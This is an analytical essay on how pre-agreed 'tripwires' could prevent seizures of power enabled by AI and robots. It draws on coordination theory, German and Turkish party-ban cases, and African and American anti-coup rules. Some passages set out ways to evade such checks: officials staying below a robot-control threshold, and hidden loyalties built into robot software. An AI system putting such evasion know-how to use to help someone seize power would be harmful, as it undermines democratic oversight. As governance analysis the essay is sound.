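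The rule therefore has to be widely understood as well as published. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that when ordinary people do the punishing, by withdrawing cooperation or damaging reputations, they need a clear, open and stable shared standard of what deserves punishment. The political scientists Dragu and Polborn make a similar argument about the administrators who carry out a ruler's orders. If everyone knows the legal limits, and knows that everyone else knows them, administrators can better predict what their colleagues will do when told to violate rights.

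Elections already serve this purpose. In the model in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), citizens can remove a ruler only if enough of them protest. Fearon showed in an earlier draft that the ruler can keep everything if citizens each know only how the ruler has treated them and small protests go unnoticed. A known election date changes this, because everyone notices a cancelled election at the same time. Citizens also learn from the results what others think of the government, so they know that a ruler who loses and stays has broken the rules. A tripwire could use fixed dates in the same way. If the robot inspector must publish a report on the first day of each quarter, a missing report is a warning that anyone can recognize without expertise.

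The model also shows two ways to defeat a public line. Weingast stresses that citizens' positions differ, which makes it hard for them to agree. If the ruler offers B a reward of 1 for staying quiet, B should resist only if it thinks the probability that A will resist is above two thirds. With a reward of 2, B gains nothing by resisting, even if it is certain that A will resist.

The other way is to make resistance less likely to succeed. If joint resistance works only with probability s, each group needs r to be above 1/(3s). When s is one half, r must be above two thirds. When s is one third or less, resistance isn't worthwhile however much the groups trust each other. Machines that replace soldiers and strikers would lower s, so a public line has to trigger resistance before too many of them have been replaced.

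### Excuses and unclear lines

People who promise to respond to an event often have a reason to decide that it hasn't happened. According to Schelling, the United States had some commitment to act when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. It did not act, and argued afterwards that nobody had violated its essential rights. Governments sometimes prepare excuses in advance. Reiter and Poast note that the United States deliberately put loopholes in its alliance treaties after 1945, such as letting each member decide how much help to give.

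A parliamentary majority from the president's own party will be tempted in the same way. Drafters can reduce the temptation by making the response take effect automatically unless legislators act to stop it. Since the robot law stops payments without a vote, a majority that wants to excuse the president has to pass a new law in public. According to Schelling, excusing a breach also discredits other commitments that the government wants people to believe. Legislators who are about to leave office may not care about this loss of credibility.

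Making a rule automatic does not ensure that people will obey it. Levinson (2011) asks how political commitments can last, such as promises to repay debts or to let reckless banks fail. The usual answer is that institutions such as courts enforce them, but then somebody has to make the president obey the courts. One possible answer, from Weingast's model, is that officials and citizens obey the rule because they expect each other to. A treasury clerk who receives an illegal order to pay for robots will find it easier to refuse if she expects other clerks to refuse too.

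That expectation depends on a line people can recognise. Schelling used "focal point" for a choice people converge on without talking because it stands out. In *The Art of Commitment*, he imagines the United States letting the Soviets take California and then trying to convince them that it would fight for Texas. Neither that promise nor one to stop them at the Mississippi would be believable, but the Mississippi promise would be less implausible than one to stop them at an unmarked place nearby.

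By this standard, 5 percent is a poor line for the robot law. A ban on any armed robot that one official can command alone would stand out much more. But the best threshold depends on the harm done by false alarms and the pace of AI progress, so it may not be a round number and may have to change. A formula that gives 5 percent this year and 3 percent next year may be accurate, but few people may be able to tell whether anyone has crossed the line. A workable compromise might be to publish a new figure on a fixed date each year and forbid changes in between.

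### Staying just below the line

An ambitious person can also use a clear line to judge how far it is safe to go. Schelling, quoted in *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021), described an intruder who starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then goes further by imperceptible degrees. Maass traces the name of this method to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who boasted that he got his rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The conditions Maass lists as making the method attractive to an expanding state include that the other side would lose a lot by retaliating, that retaliation is unlikely to reverse the gain, and that the aggressor can calm fears of further advances. All three might hold for an elected leader with a loyal majority.

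The robot law has this kind of gap. It limits only what each official can command, so eleven officials loyal to the same leader could command 4.9 percent each, or 53.9 percent of the robots together, without breaking the law. Three of them would exceed the 10 percent that Davidson thought might be enough for a coup. Drafters could close this gap by adding up the shares of everyone the same leader can dismiss. They could also count robots across the army, the police and the border guard, and measure growth over several years as well as the current share. Each addition would make the rule harder to evade but also harder for the public to understand.

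Small steps can also weaken resistance to the larger ones that follow. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, studies legitimate acts whose legitimacy many people doubt. His example is Senate Republicans' refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee, which he treats as legitimate for the sake of argument. Some citizens protest such an act and others accept it. Each side then suspects the other of caring more about its party than about the rules, so fewer people expect their neighbours to join them in resisting a real abuse, and r falls in the two-group model. An aspiring autocrat therefore has a reason to seek out acts of doubtful legitimacy.

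Ingham's argument is theoretical, and he does not measure how much trust one such act destroys. If he is right, a tripwire that goes off on disputed evidence does the same damage, because the country divides over whether the response is a defence of the constitution or a partisan attack. Citizens can also mobilise against a seizure that is not happening. Ingham reads the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol partly this way, as the work of people convinced by leaders that the election was stolen.

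Someone who can't stay below the threshold may hide the breach instead. A secret loyalty in a robot's software, for example, would leave the official count at zero. The count is useful only if inspectors may examine the software and the law treats refusing to admit them as a breach. Otherwise, hiding a breach could carry a lower penalty than admitting it.

### Public or undisclosed thresholds

Schelling argues that deterrence often works by leaving the next move to the opponent, who has to know what that move will set off. He was objecting to a 1954 article by John Foster Dulles, then US Secretary of State, which proposed that the enemy should not know in advance when, where and how the United States would react to aggression. The objection also bears on keeping lines secret if publishing them invites evasion.

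Secrecy does help against salami tactics. Suppose a court draws the robot threshold at random between 1 and 9 percent and seals it. An official who would have stopped at 4.9 percent under the public rule now has a 49 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. A cautious plotter would stop much earlier, but so would an innocent official, who might avoid useful purchases for fear of a scandal.

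But citizens cannot coordinate resistance to the breach of a threshold they have never heard of, and when the government reveals it, its opponents will say that it was just made up. An executive could also abuse a secret threshold by announcing that a rival had crossed it. It is safer to publish the indicator, the threshold and the response, and to keep only the dates and methods of extra inspections secret. Tax authorities do much the same when they publish the law but choose whom to audit without warning.

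Even a published line may not convince the people it is meant for. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described an American defence perimeter that appeared to leave out South Korea, and some historians have blamed the speech for the North Korean invasion. Reiter and Poast cite documents in which Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen". These officials judged American intentions by other evidence, such as how soon troops could arrive. A would-be dictator will probably judge a commitment in the same way, by checking whether the inspector has a budget and whether the treasury has ever stopped a payment.

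### Would powerful actors agree to be bound?

Tripwires need the consent of at least some of the people they would restrain. Forethought argues that "even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections" if they reason from behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Nobody yet knows which company or official will be able to seize power with AI, and most of those who hope to will end up under someone else's rule.

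Whether rivals should agree to limits depends on each one's chance of seizing power and how much they value sharing it. Suppose one of five equally placed rivals will seize power if there are no limits. Each values ruling at 100, sharing power at 40, and living under a rival's rule at 0. Without limits, each has a one in five chance of ruling, for an expected value of 20. With effective limits, each gets 40, so all five should agree. A rival whose chance of seizing power rose above 40 percent would refuse. If sharing power were worth 80, because a rich and free life already gives people most of what they want, even a rival with a 75 percent chance should agree.

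The argument therefore works best early, while the race is open, and with people who don't have an extreme desire for power. It is also weaker if a seizure is unlikely. If there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone will seize power without limits, the gain from agreeing falls from 20 to 2. A company would then refuse if it expected to lose more than that from inspections and delays. Overconfidence is also a problem. Five rivals who each put their own chance of winning at 50 percent would all refuse, although their estimates cannot all be right.

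A bigger difficulty is that the rivals' uncertainty ends once one of them comes out ahead. That rival can then compare 100 with 40, and has no reason to keep the promise just because they were once uncertain. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections on the way to seizing power. It hopes that a broad consensus will let powerful actors keep each other in check, and that some leaders will never consider a seizure unless they see a clear opportunity. Both hopes depend on the losing rivals keeping enough power to enforce the deal. They have the strongest motive to enforce it, but they also need access to comparable AI systems and a clear line at which to act together.

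The winner may also need a reason to stay in the agreement. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* summarises economists' conditions for a self-enforcing constitution, including clear public limits on rulers and an exchange that benefits both rulers and citizens. A leading AI company might accept limits in return for secure property and protection from a government takeover. Such bargains can last a long time and still break over a single issue. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery.

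## What does the banning of anti-democratic parties teach about timing?

Several democracies let courts ban parties that would use their freedoms to abolish democracy. These bans are meant to stop some seizures of power before they begin. Scholars call the doctrine behind them militant democracy, and have argued since the 1930s about how early a democracy may act.

The best-known provision for banning anti-democratic parties is Article 21 of the German constitution, the Basic Law. It covers parties that, judging by their aims or their supporters' behaviour, seek to impair or abolish the free democratic order or to endanger the country's existence. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that either chamber of parliament or the federal government can apply for a ban, and that the Federal Constitutional Court decides. Of the seven parts of a tripwire, Article 21 has an indicator,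 a decision-maker and a response. But it sets no deadline, obliges nobody to apply, and does not specify how dangerous a party must be.

### Popper, Loewenstein and Kelsen

Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, described in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), is that a society that tolerates everyone, including people bent on destroying tolerance, will end up with none. Popper thought it would be "most unwise" to suppress an intolerant movement while argument and public opinion can keep it in check, though people often quote the note as a licence to suppress intolerant views. He still claimed the right to use force, because such a movement may refuse to argue and teach its followers to answer with "their fists or pistols".

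A movement's turn to violence is easy to see, but it is much harder to tell when argument is about to stop working, and Popper offered no way to measure that.

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power, wanted democracies to act sooner. He coined the term "militant democracy" in two 1937 articles, both titled *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*. He saw fascism more as a technique for winning power than as a set of ideas. Fascists used the rights to assemble, publish and sit in parliament against the system that granted them, so he considered debate a poor defence. He thought democracies should fight back even at the risk of violating their own principles. His second article catalogued the laws that European states had already passed. Some banned subversive parties, while others banned private militias and political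 uniforms. Courts could enforce the bans on militias and uniforms without deciding what anyone believed.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had rejected this approach in *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy"), a 1932 essay. He argued that a democracy that uses force to survive against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. In his view, democrats must stay true to their flag even as the ship sinks, and can only hope that the ideal of freedom will one day revive.

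Popper's condition rules out a ban while argument still works, and Kelsen's objection is strongest once the anti-democrats have a majority. A legitimate ban has to come between those two points, and a fast-growing movement may leave very little time to act. The usual reply to Kelsen is that a majority that abolishes elections takes the choice away from every later majority. His hope that democracy will return also assumes that dictatorships end, which is much less safe to assume if AI can block the usual ways of removing a ruler.

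### How courts turned the dilemma into tests

The German court has banned two parties, both in the 1950s. The Socialist Reich Party (SRP), a successor to the Nazi party, won 11 percent in the state of Lower Saxony in May 1951. The government applied for a ban that November, and the court granted it within a year. The government applied to ban the Communist Party (KPD) in the same month, but the court did not rule until August 1956, when the party was down to about 2 percent of the national vote. The judges held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. Prosecutors went on to investigate well over 100,000 suspected communists by the late 1960s.

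The next case, against the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), collapsed in 2003 before the court had considered how dangerous the party was. *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017) attributes the collapse mainly to informants whom the domestic intelligence agencies had kept in the party's upper ranks. If paid agents help to write a party's speeches, judges cannot be sure whose aims the speeches express. Observers of an AI programme could spoil their evidence in the same way by taking part in the decisions they were supposed to report.

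A second application produced the ruling that now governs German bans. The court found that the NPD was working systematically to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. It still refused a ban because it saw no indications that the party would succeed, as the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains. A ban is the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one", according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017). Since the ruling, applicants have needed specific and weighty evidence that success is at least possible. With this requirement, which lawyers call potentiality, the court dropped its 1956 position.

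The European Court of Human Rights had meanwhile faced a much stronger party. Refah Partisi, the Islamist Welfare Party, came first in Turkey's 1995 election with about 22 percent and led a coalition government from June 1996. An opinion poll in January 1997 put it at 38 percent. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it a year later, and in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003) the European court unanimously upheld the decision. It asked three questions:

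1. Is there plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent?
2. Can the court attribute the leaders' and members' acts and speeches to the party as a whole?
3. Do those acts and speeches give a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy?

The judges added that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its programme. They thought Refah was large enough to have a real chance of governing without having to compromise with coalition partners.

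| Party | Support beforehand | Application to ruling | Outcome | Danger the court required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRP | 11% in one state (1951) | 11 months | Banned | None beyond hostile aims |
| KPD | 2% nationally (1953) | 57 months | Banned | None beyond actively hostile aims |
| NPD | 1% nationally (2013) | 37 months | Not banned | Success at least possible |
| Refah | 22% nationally (1995) | 8 months | Dissolved | Sufficiently imminent risk |

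The potentiality requirement protects parties too weak to be a threat, which the 1956 test did not. But it also means that nobody can ban a party until it has grown, when banning it is harder. By then it may have millions of voters, other parties may need its support, and judges may fear the consequences of a ban. In Turkey, for example, politicians from Refah's banned successor founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won 47 percent of the vote in 2007. In 2008, six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to close it, one short of the seven needed, and the court halved its state funding instead. Its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, later concentrated power in a strong presidency. But in 2008 many European observers saw the AKP as a democratising force and the attempt to close it as an abuse, so even in hindsight it is not clear that the court should have closed the party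 then.

Germany has partly solved this problem. In 2017 parliament amended the constitution to let the court cut off a hostile party's public funding without proof of potentiality. In 2024 the court cut off funding for six years to the NPD, which by then had renamed itself Die Heimat. This fits the rule that a less harmful response can have a lower threshold.

### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD) started in 2013 as a small party opposed to the euro. In September 2026 it won close to 44 percent of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt (Cook, *Germany's Far-Right AfD Narrowly Loses Key Vote To Run State*, 2026). It held only 39 of the 83 seats, and Germany's other main parties have long refused to work with it, a policy they call the firewall. But on 8 December its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, won 44 votes in a second secret ballot and became the first far-right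 state premier since the Second World War. At least five lawmakers from outside the party must have backed him (Inquisitr, *AfD's Ulrich Siegmund wins Saxony-Anhalt premiership with 44 votes*, 2026).

The firewall was a promise to resist together, but because the ballot was secret, nobody faced consequences for breaking it. The Straits Times' *German parties hunt for consensus candidate to block AfD's Siegmund* (2026) noted the day before the vote that the AfD's candidate for speaker had won 48 votes in October. That was a warning, because it meant some members of other parties had already defected.

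Lawyers who wanted to ban the NPD could prove its aims but not its potential to achieve them. The AfD plainly has that potential, but its aims are disputed, including whether its most extreme members speak for the whole party. The federal domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as "confirmed right-wing extremist" in May 2025. In February 2026 a Cologne court ordered the agency to stop using the label until judges could decide whether it was lawful (Shelton and Hallam, *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*, 2026). The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, concluded in an opinion of some 1,500 pages that the party is unconstitutional (*Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung*, 2026).

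Lawyers and politicians also disagree about timing. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported on an August open letter in which at least 1,051 jurists called for an immediate application to ban the AfD. A month later Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the attempt unwise and said a ban had no chance (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026). *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running record kept by the news organisation Correctiv, includes a May 2026 poll that found 47 percent against a ban and 38 percent in favour, and a warning from the Bavarian leader Markus Söder that proceedings could make the party a martyr. Two prominent politicians, Cem Özdemir and Boris Pistorius, proposed a narrower case against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on four eastern state branches.

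On the day of Siegmund's election, ten of the sixteen states backed a working group to examine a ban and milder measures such as a funding cut. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, will consider the plan on 18 December 2026 and the group should deliver its results by November 2027. Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, supported the plan but said a ban could not be the answer to the election of an AfD premier.

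If the Bundesrat applied as soon as the group reported, the court would rule around the end of 2030 at the pace of the NPD case, or in October 2028 at the pace of the SRP case. The AfD hopes to win national power in 2029, so only a fast case would finish before then.

The AfD is also gaining influence over the people who monitor it. Saxony-Anhalt's intelligence office, which classified the party's state branch as extremist in 2023, is part of the state's interior ministry, which Siegmund's government will run. Wüst is right that winning an election is no evidence of hostile aims, but it gives the winner control of an office that collects such evidence. A tripwire for executive coups would need an observer whom the winner of an election cannot appoint or dismiss.

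### Romania's annulled election

Romania acted much later in the process. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23 percent. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu and suggesting Russian involvement. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and when Romanians abroad were already voting, the court annulled the whole election.

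The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round with 41 percent, but the centrist Nicușor Dan beat him in the run-off with about 54 percent. Supporters of the annulment can argue that it stopped a manipulated election and that voters then had a real choice, while critics can point out that first-round support for nationalists rose.

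The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu, which complicated the account of foreign interference. The court acted so late that only an extreme response could still be effective, and the judges had only two days to weigh the declassified reports. If there had been an agreed rule about undeclared campaign money, and platforms had been required to report it, a fine or a public warning might have come weeks earlier.

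### Do bans work, and how often do governments misuse them?

Bourne and Casal Bértoa (2017), in *Mapping "Militant Democracy"*, surveyed 37 European democracies from 1945 to 2015 and found that about half had banned at least one party. It is much harder to say whether the bans protected democracy, because governments choose whom to ban. Suppose nine in ten small extremist parties would fade away without a ban. If governments ban only such parties, nine in ten banned parties will disappear even if bans have no effect. West Germany's SRP and KPD never recovered from their bans, but the country's economy was booming and the KPD had lost most of its voters before the ruling.

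Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing countries that faced similar threats. Giovanni Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* (2005) compares Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Finland, where democracy survived strong extremist parties between the wars, with Italy and Germany, where it fell. The survivors restricted extremists, but their moderate parties also held together. When the Belgian fascist Léon Degrelle forced a by-election in Brussels in 1937, the other parties united behind the prime minister, who won about three quarters of the vote. With five countries and several measures in each, nobody can isolate the effect of a ban. Czechoslovakia also shows how a ban can fail. Its German Nazi party dissolved itself in 1933 as the government prepared to ban it, and two years later a new Sudeten German party won more votes than any other party in the country.

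Tim Bale (2007) examined cases in Turkey, Spain and Belgium in *Are Bans on Political Parties Bound to Turn Out Badly?* and concluded that critics had exaggerated the harm. In *The Good, the Bad and the Voter*, van Spanje and de Vreese (2015) studied a milder measure with better data, surveying the same Dutch voters before and after a court ordered the prosecution of the politician Geert Wilders for hate speech. Support for his party rose by one to five percentage points among voters who moderately favoured the assimilation of minorities. Surveying the same voters twice avoids comparing different parties, but it measures a short-term reaction to a trial that left the party free to compete.

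Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often party bans are misused, since scholars would first have to agree on which parties were a real threat, but Cambodia and Thailand offer clear and serious cases. Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in November 2017, a few months after it had won about 44 percent in local elections. The ruling party took every seat in parliament the next year, so a power meant to prevent entrenchment had helped to entrench it. In 2024, Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved Move Forward, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election, for campaigning to soften the law against insulting the monarchy.

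German law makes this kind of abuse harder. Politicians can apply for a ban, but only the court can impose one, and at least six of its eight judges must agree. These safeguards also make a ban slower, and they offer no protection once a government has captured the court.

### Objections of principle

Some critics would object to bans even if the bans worked. In *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman argue that any decision about who counts as an enemy of democracy is arbitrary, because the people cannot democratically decide who may take part in democratic decisions. Fixing the criteria years beforehand and applying them to everyone answers part of this objection, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular party meets them.

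Alexander Kirshner defends a limited form of militancy in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). He holds that anti-democrats keep their claim to take part in politics, so excluding them wrongs them even when it is justified. A state should therefore step in only to stop people from violating others' political rights, go no further than it must, and aim to bring those it excludes back into politics. Legal action over the British National Party's whites-only membership rule fits this pattern. The party dropped the rule in 2010 and remained free to stand in elections.

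Kirshner's approach spares parties that merely hold hateful opinions, but it allows action only after harmful conduct. That delay is a serious weakness if the first clear violation makes all later resistance useless. A defender could reply that plotters usually violate smaller rights first, for example by intimidating officials. The Nazis did, but someone who can replace officials with software may have less need to.

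In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence*, Malkopoulou and Norman (2018) argue that militant democracy is elitist because it lets judges and officials decide which citizens may compete for power. They also think Kelsen's reliance on procedures leaves democracy too exposed. Their alternative draws on the Weimar jurist Hermann Heller, who thought democracy could not survive extreme social inequality. A state that prevents some citizens from dominating others gives people fewer reasons to support an extremist. This defence has to begin many years before a crisis. It also works by changing what voters want, so it offers little protection against someone who does not need their votes.

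### Where the analogy with AI holds

The comparison is closest for an elected leader who uses AI to carry out an executive coup. Such a leader has a party, makes speeches that a court can read, and can weaken the observers after taking office, as the AfD now could in Saxony-Anhalt. Kelsen's objection applies here to a tripwire that removed the leader from office, because it might override a majority, but a tripwire that only limited how many armed robots the leader could command would leave the voters' choice in place.

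It is much weaker for a company executive or a small group of officials. A party has to announce at least some of its aims to win votes, and elections regularly show how strong it is. A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI can keep its aims to itself and may never have to reveal its strength. Courts that applied the NPD test to an AI company would probably find great potential and no proof of hostile aims until very late. A better rule would ignore aims and regulate the capability for everybody, as the interwar laws against private militias did. Because such a rule will catch many innocent actors, its first response has to be mild.

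Voters also slow a party down. The AfD needed thirteen years to win its first state government, and even then Siegmund depended on at least five lawmakers from other parties. A group whose AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials might not need voters or allies. Its capabilities could also grow several times over in a year, so a 37-month court case would be too slow to stop it.

A small group may be easier to stop than a party in two respects. After a ban, a party's voters can still support a successor, whereas a group whose power depends on computers and robots loses much of it when others take control of the machines, provided nobody has copied the software elsewhere. A false alarm also does less damage to democracy. Banning a party by mistake deprives perhaps millions of people of their chosen representatives, while suspending a company's robot deliveries for a month costs money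 that a court can order the state to repay.

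## How have pre-agreed responses to coups worked in practice?

Some rules set out in advance the response to a specific event, usually a coup. Unlike a party ban, which requires a court to predict what the party would do with power, these rules apply only after the event has happened. Governments have had to apply them many times, so these rules are the closest real test of a tripwire against a seizure of power.

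| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Unconstitutional change of government | A council of 15 member states | Suspension from the union |
| Inter-American Democratic Charter | Unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order | Two thirds of member states | Suspension from the Organization of American States |
| US aid law | The military plays a decisive role in deposing an elected leader | Secretary of State | Most aid to the government stops |
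| Article 7, EU Treaty | Serious and persistent breach of EU values | All other member states, unanimously | Loss of voting rights |
| Article 77, South Korean constitution | Martial law | A majority of all members of parliament | The president must lift it |

None of these rules gives the decision-maker a deadline in hours or days. Only the South Korean one operates inside the country where the seizure takes place.

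### Suspension and the threat of force in Africa

The African Union (AU) took over its rule against unconstitutional changes of government from its predecessor, which in 2000 listed the events that count. The list includes military coups and a losing president's refusal to leave office. A 2007 charter extended the list to constitutional amendments that prevent a democratic change of government. It also bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore democracy.

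The African Union has mostly kept its promise to suspend countries after military coups. According to ISS Africa's *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*, it has suspended every country that has had a coup since 2003 except Chad. That count leaves out Zimbabwe, where the army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home in 2017 and denied that this was a coup. ISS Africa's *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* lists seven suspensions between June 2019 and August 2023. The African Union suspended Gabon a day after its coup and Niger nearly four weeks after.

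Even a quick suspension from the African Union (AU) comes after the officers have taken control of the army and the treasury. Security analyst Fidel Amakye Owusu, quoted in ADF Magazine's *AU Under Scrutiny Over Inability to Prevent Wave of Coups* (2025), calls the AU's rules reactionary rather than proactive. Suspension also penalises the country more than the person who took power, and the AU can't suspend a country twice at once, as with Burkina Faso, which was already suspended when it had its second coup of 2022. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* recounts that in Mali, the officer behind the August 2020 coup arrested the interim president nine months later and justified the arrest as a defence of the transition.

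The AU has been less strict about letting countries back in. It readmitted Egypt in 2014 and Gabon in 2025 after their coup leaders had won presidential elections. It never suspended Chad, where a military council installed the late president's son in 2021. Amani Africa's *Coup d’état continues to surge* argues that such decisions have turned a "bright red line" into "a negotiable constraint", which officers can plan around.

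ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, has gone further and threatened force. On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS closed borders, froze Niger's assets and gave the officers a week to reinstate him, saying it might use force if they refused. By the time the deadline passed on 6 August, Nigeria's Senate had urged its president to look for a political solution, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso had said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war on them too. ECOWAS activated its standby force on 10 August but never sent it in. In February 2024 it lifted most of its sanctions while Bazoum was still a prisoner, and a year later Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc.

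Similar threats worked in two other countries. Yahya Jammeh, president of the Gambia, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. ECOWAS troops were waiting at the border when his term ended on 19 January 2017. They crossed that day, after the winner took the oath of office in Senegal, and Jammeh went into exile two days later. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon was still free and asked for help, and Nigerian jets struck the mutineers the same day.

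In both successful cases, the lawful president could invite the troops in, and the opponent was weak. The Gambian deadline was also known weeks ahead, so ECOWAS could move its soldiers before the deadline passed. In Niger, ECOWAS announced a deadline and only then tried to assemble the troops and political support to enforce it, while the officers consolidated their power.

### Who decides that it was a coup

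The Organization of American States (OAS) responded quickly and unanimously to the 2009 coup in Honduras, but the deposed president never returned to office. Soldiers seized Manuel Zelaya on 28 June and flew him to Costa Rica, after he had defied the courts by pressing ahead with a poll on rewriting the constitution. Congress replaced him with its speaker, Roberto Micheletti. The OAS gave the new government 72 hours to restore Zelaya and then suspended Honduras, the first suspension under its Democratic Charter. Micheletti held out until the election already scheduled for that November, and its winner took office in January 2010. The OAS readmitted Honduras in 2011, after Zelaya was able to return to the country.

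Since the 1980s, the US Congress has barred most aid to a government if the military has deposed its elected leader. But the law doesn't say when the State Department must decide whether that has happened. In July 2013, the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. The department argued that the law did not require it to decide whether the removal met the law's terms, and it never did. It held back some weapons and cash that October, after security forces had killed hundreds of protesters in a single day, and released the weapons in 2015.

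After the 2023 coup in Niger, the US State Department took 76 days to formally find that a coup had taken place. American officials had a reason to hesitate, since the United States had about a thousand troops and a drone base there. Niger's new rulers ended the military agreement with the United States in March 2024, and the troops left within months.

Soldiers had removed an elected president in both countries, so the facts can't explain the different outcomes. The official who declares a coup also has to deal with the loss of an ally, and the law lets that official stay silent. Congress could make silence impossible by stopping aid automatically after 30 days unless the Secretary of State certifies that no coup took place. A secretary who wanted to protect an ally would then have to make a public statement that was obviously false.

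### Leaders who dismantle the checks on themselves

Most of these rules work worse against executive coups. The American law doesn't apply when an elected president shuts down parliament, because nobody has deposed the president. The AU's charter covers leaders who rewrite constitutions, but the AU rarely enforces that part. In 2020 President Alpha Condé of Guinea pushed through a new constitution and used it to win a third term, but the AU did not suspend Guinea. When soldiers overthrew him in September 2021, the AU suspended Guinea within a week.

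ECDPM, a European think tank, concludes that the African rules have loopholes that leaders frequently exploit with little decisive pushback. One reason is that the judges are themselves governments, some of whose leaders have extended their own time in office. The legal scholar Eki Yemisi Omorogbe put the suspicion into the title of her article, *A Club of Incumbents?*

The OAS has a similar problem with Venezuela, the standard example of an executive coup. Its charter covers an "unconstitutional alteration" of the constitutional regime as well as an interruption. In June 2018 nineteen states voted for a resolution that opened the way to suspending Venezuela, but suspension needed 24 votes. Everyone could name the day democracy stopped in Honduras, but governments could disagree about when it had stopped in Venezuela, or whether it had stopped at all.

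Article 7 of the EU Treaty is the one international rule on the list written mainly for gradual abuses by elected governments. In its first stage, four fifths of the member states can declare a "clear risk" of a serious breach. Stripping a country of its vote requires the other governments to agree unanimously that there is a serious and persistent breach. The European Commission started the first stage against Poland in December 2017, over laws that gave politicians control of the courts, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each country promised to veto sanctions on the other. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after voters had replaced the government. Ministers held their first hearing on Hungary in September 2019, but by late 2025 they had not voted on whether there was a clear risk.

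The EU acted faster against Hungary by freezing funds than by trying to suspend its voting rights, a stronger penalty that has a higher voting threshold and was never imposed. Under a 2020 regulation, a qualified majority of member governments, which no single country can block, may suspend EU funds when failings in the rule of law endanger the EU budget. The Commission proposed using the regulation against Hungary in September 2022, and governments froze about €6.3 billion that December. Hungary's government adopted some judicial reforms to recover other frozen money, but it kept control of the state.

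### Do the rules make coups rarer?

Africa had about four coup attempts a year between 1960 and 2000 and about two a year over the next two decades, according to Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's data. With roughly fifty countries, the average yearly risk per country fell from about 8 percent to 4 percent. In *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) gave the African Union's (AU) policy on coups some of the credit. ISS Africa goes further, describing "evident success" for sanctions between 1960 and 2019, but the AU did not exist until 2002.

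The Cold War also ended around the same time, so the superpowers stopped sponsoring friendly officers, and many African economies began to grow faster. Nine seizures of power then took place between August 2020 and August 2023, with the same rule still in force. If the rule deters anyone, its effect must depend on conditions that had changed by 2020, perhaps including how seriously officers took it.

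Selection effects make studies that compare countries hard to interpret. *Defending Democracy with International Law* (Wobig, 2015) reported fewer coup attempts against democracies that belonged to organisations with anti-coup clauses, but governments secure enough to sign such clauses may have been safer anyway. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) found that coup leaders tend to lose power sooner when foreign governments and international organisations react with hostility. However, those governments and organisations may also condemn a coup more strongly when it already looks likely to fail.

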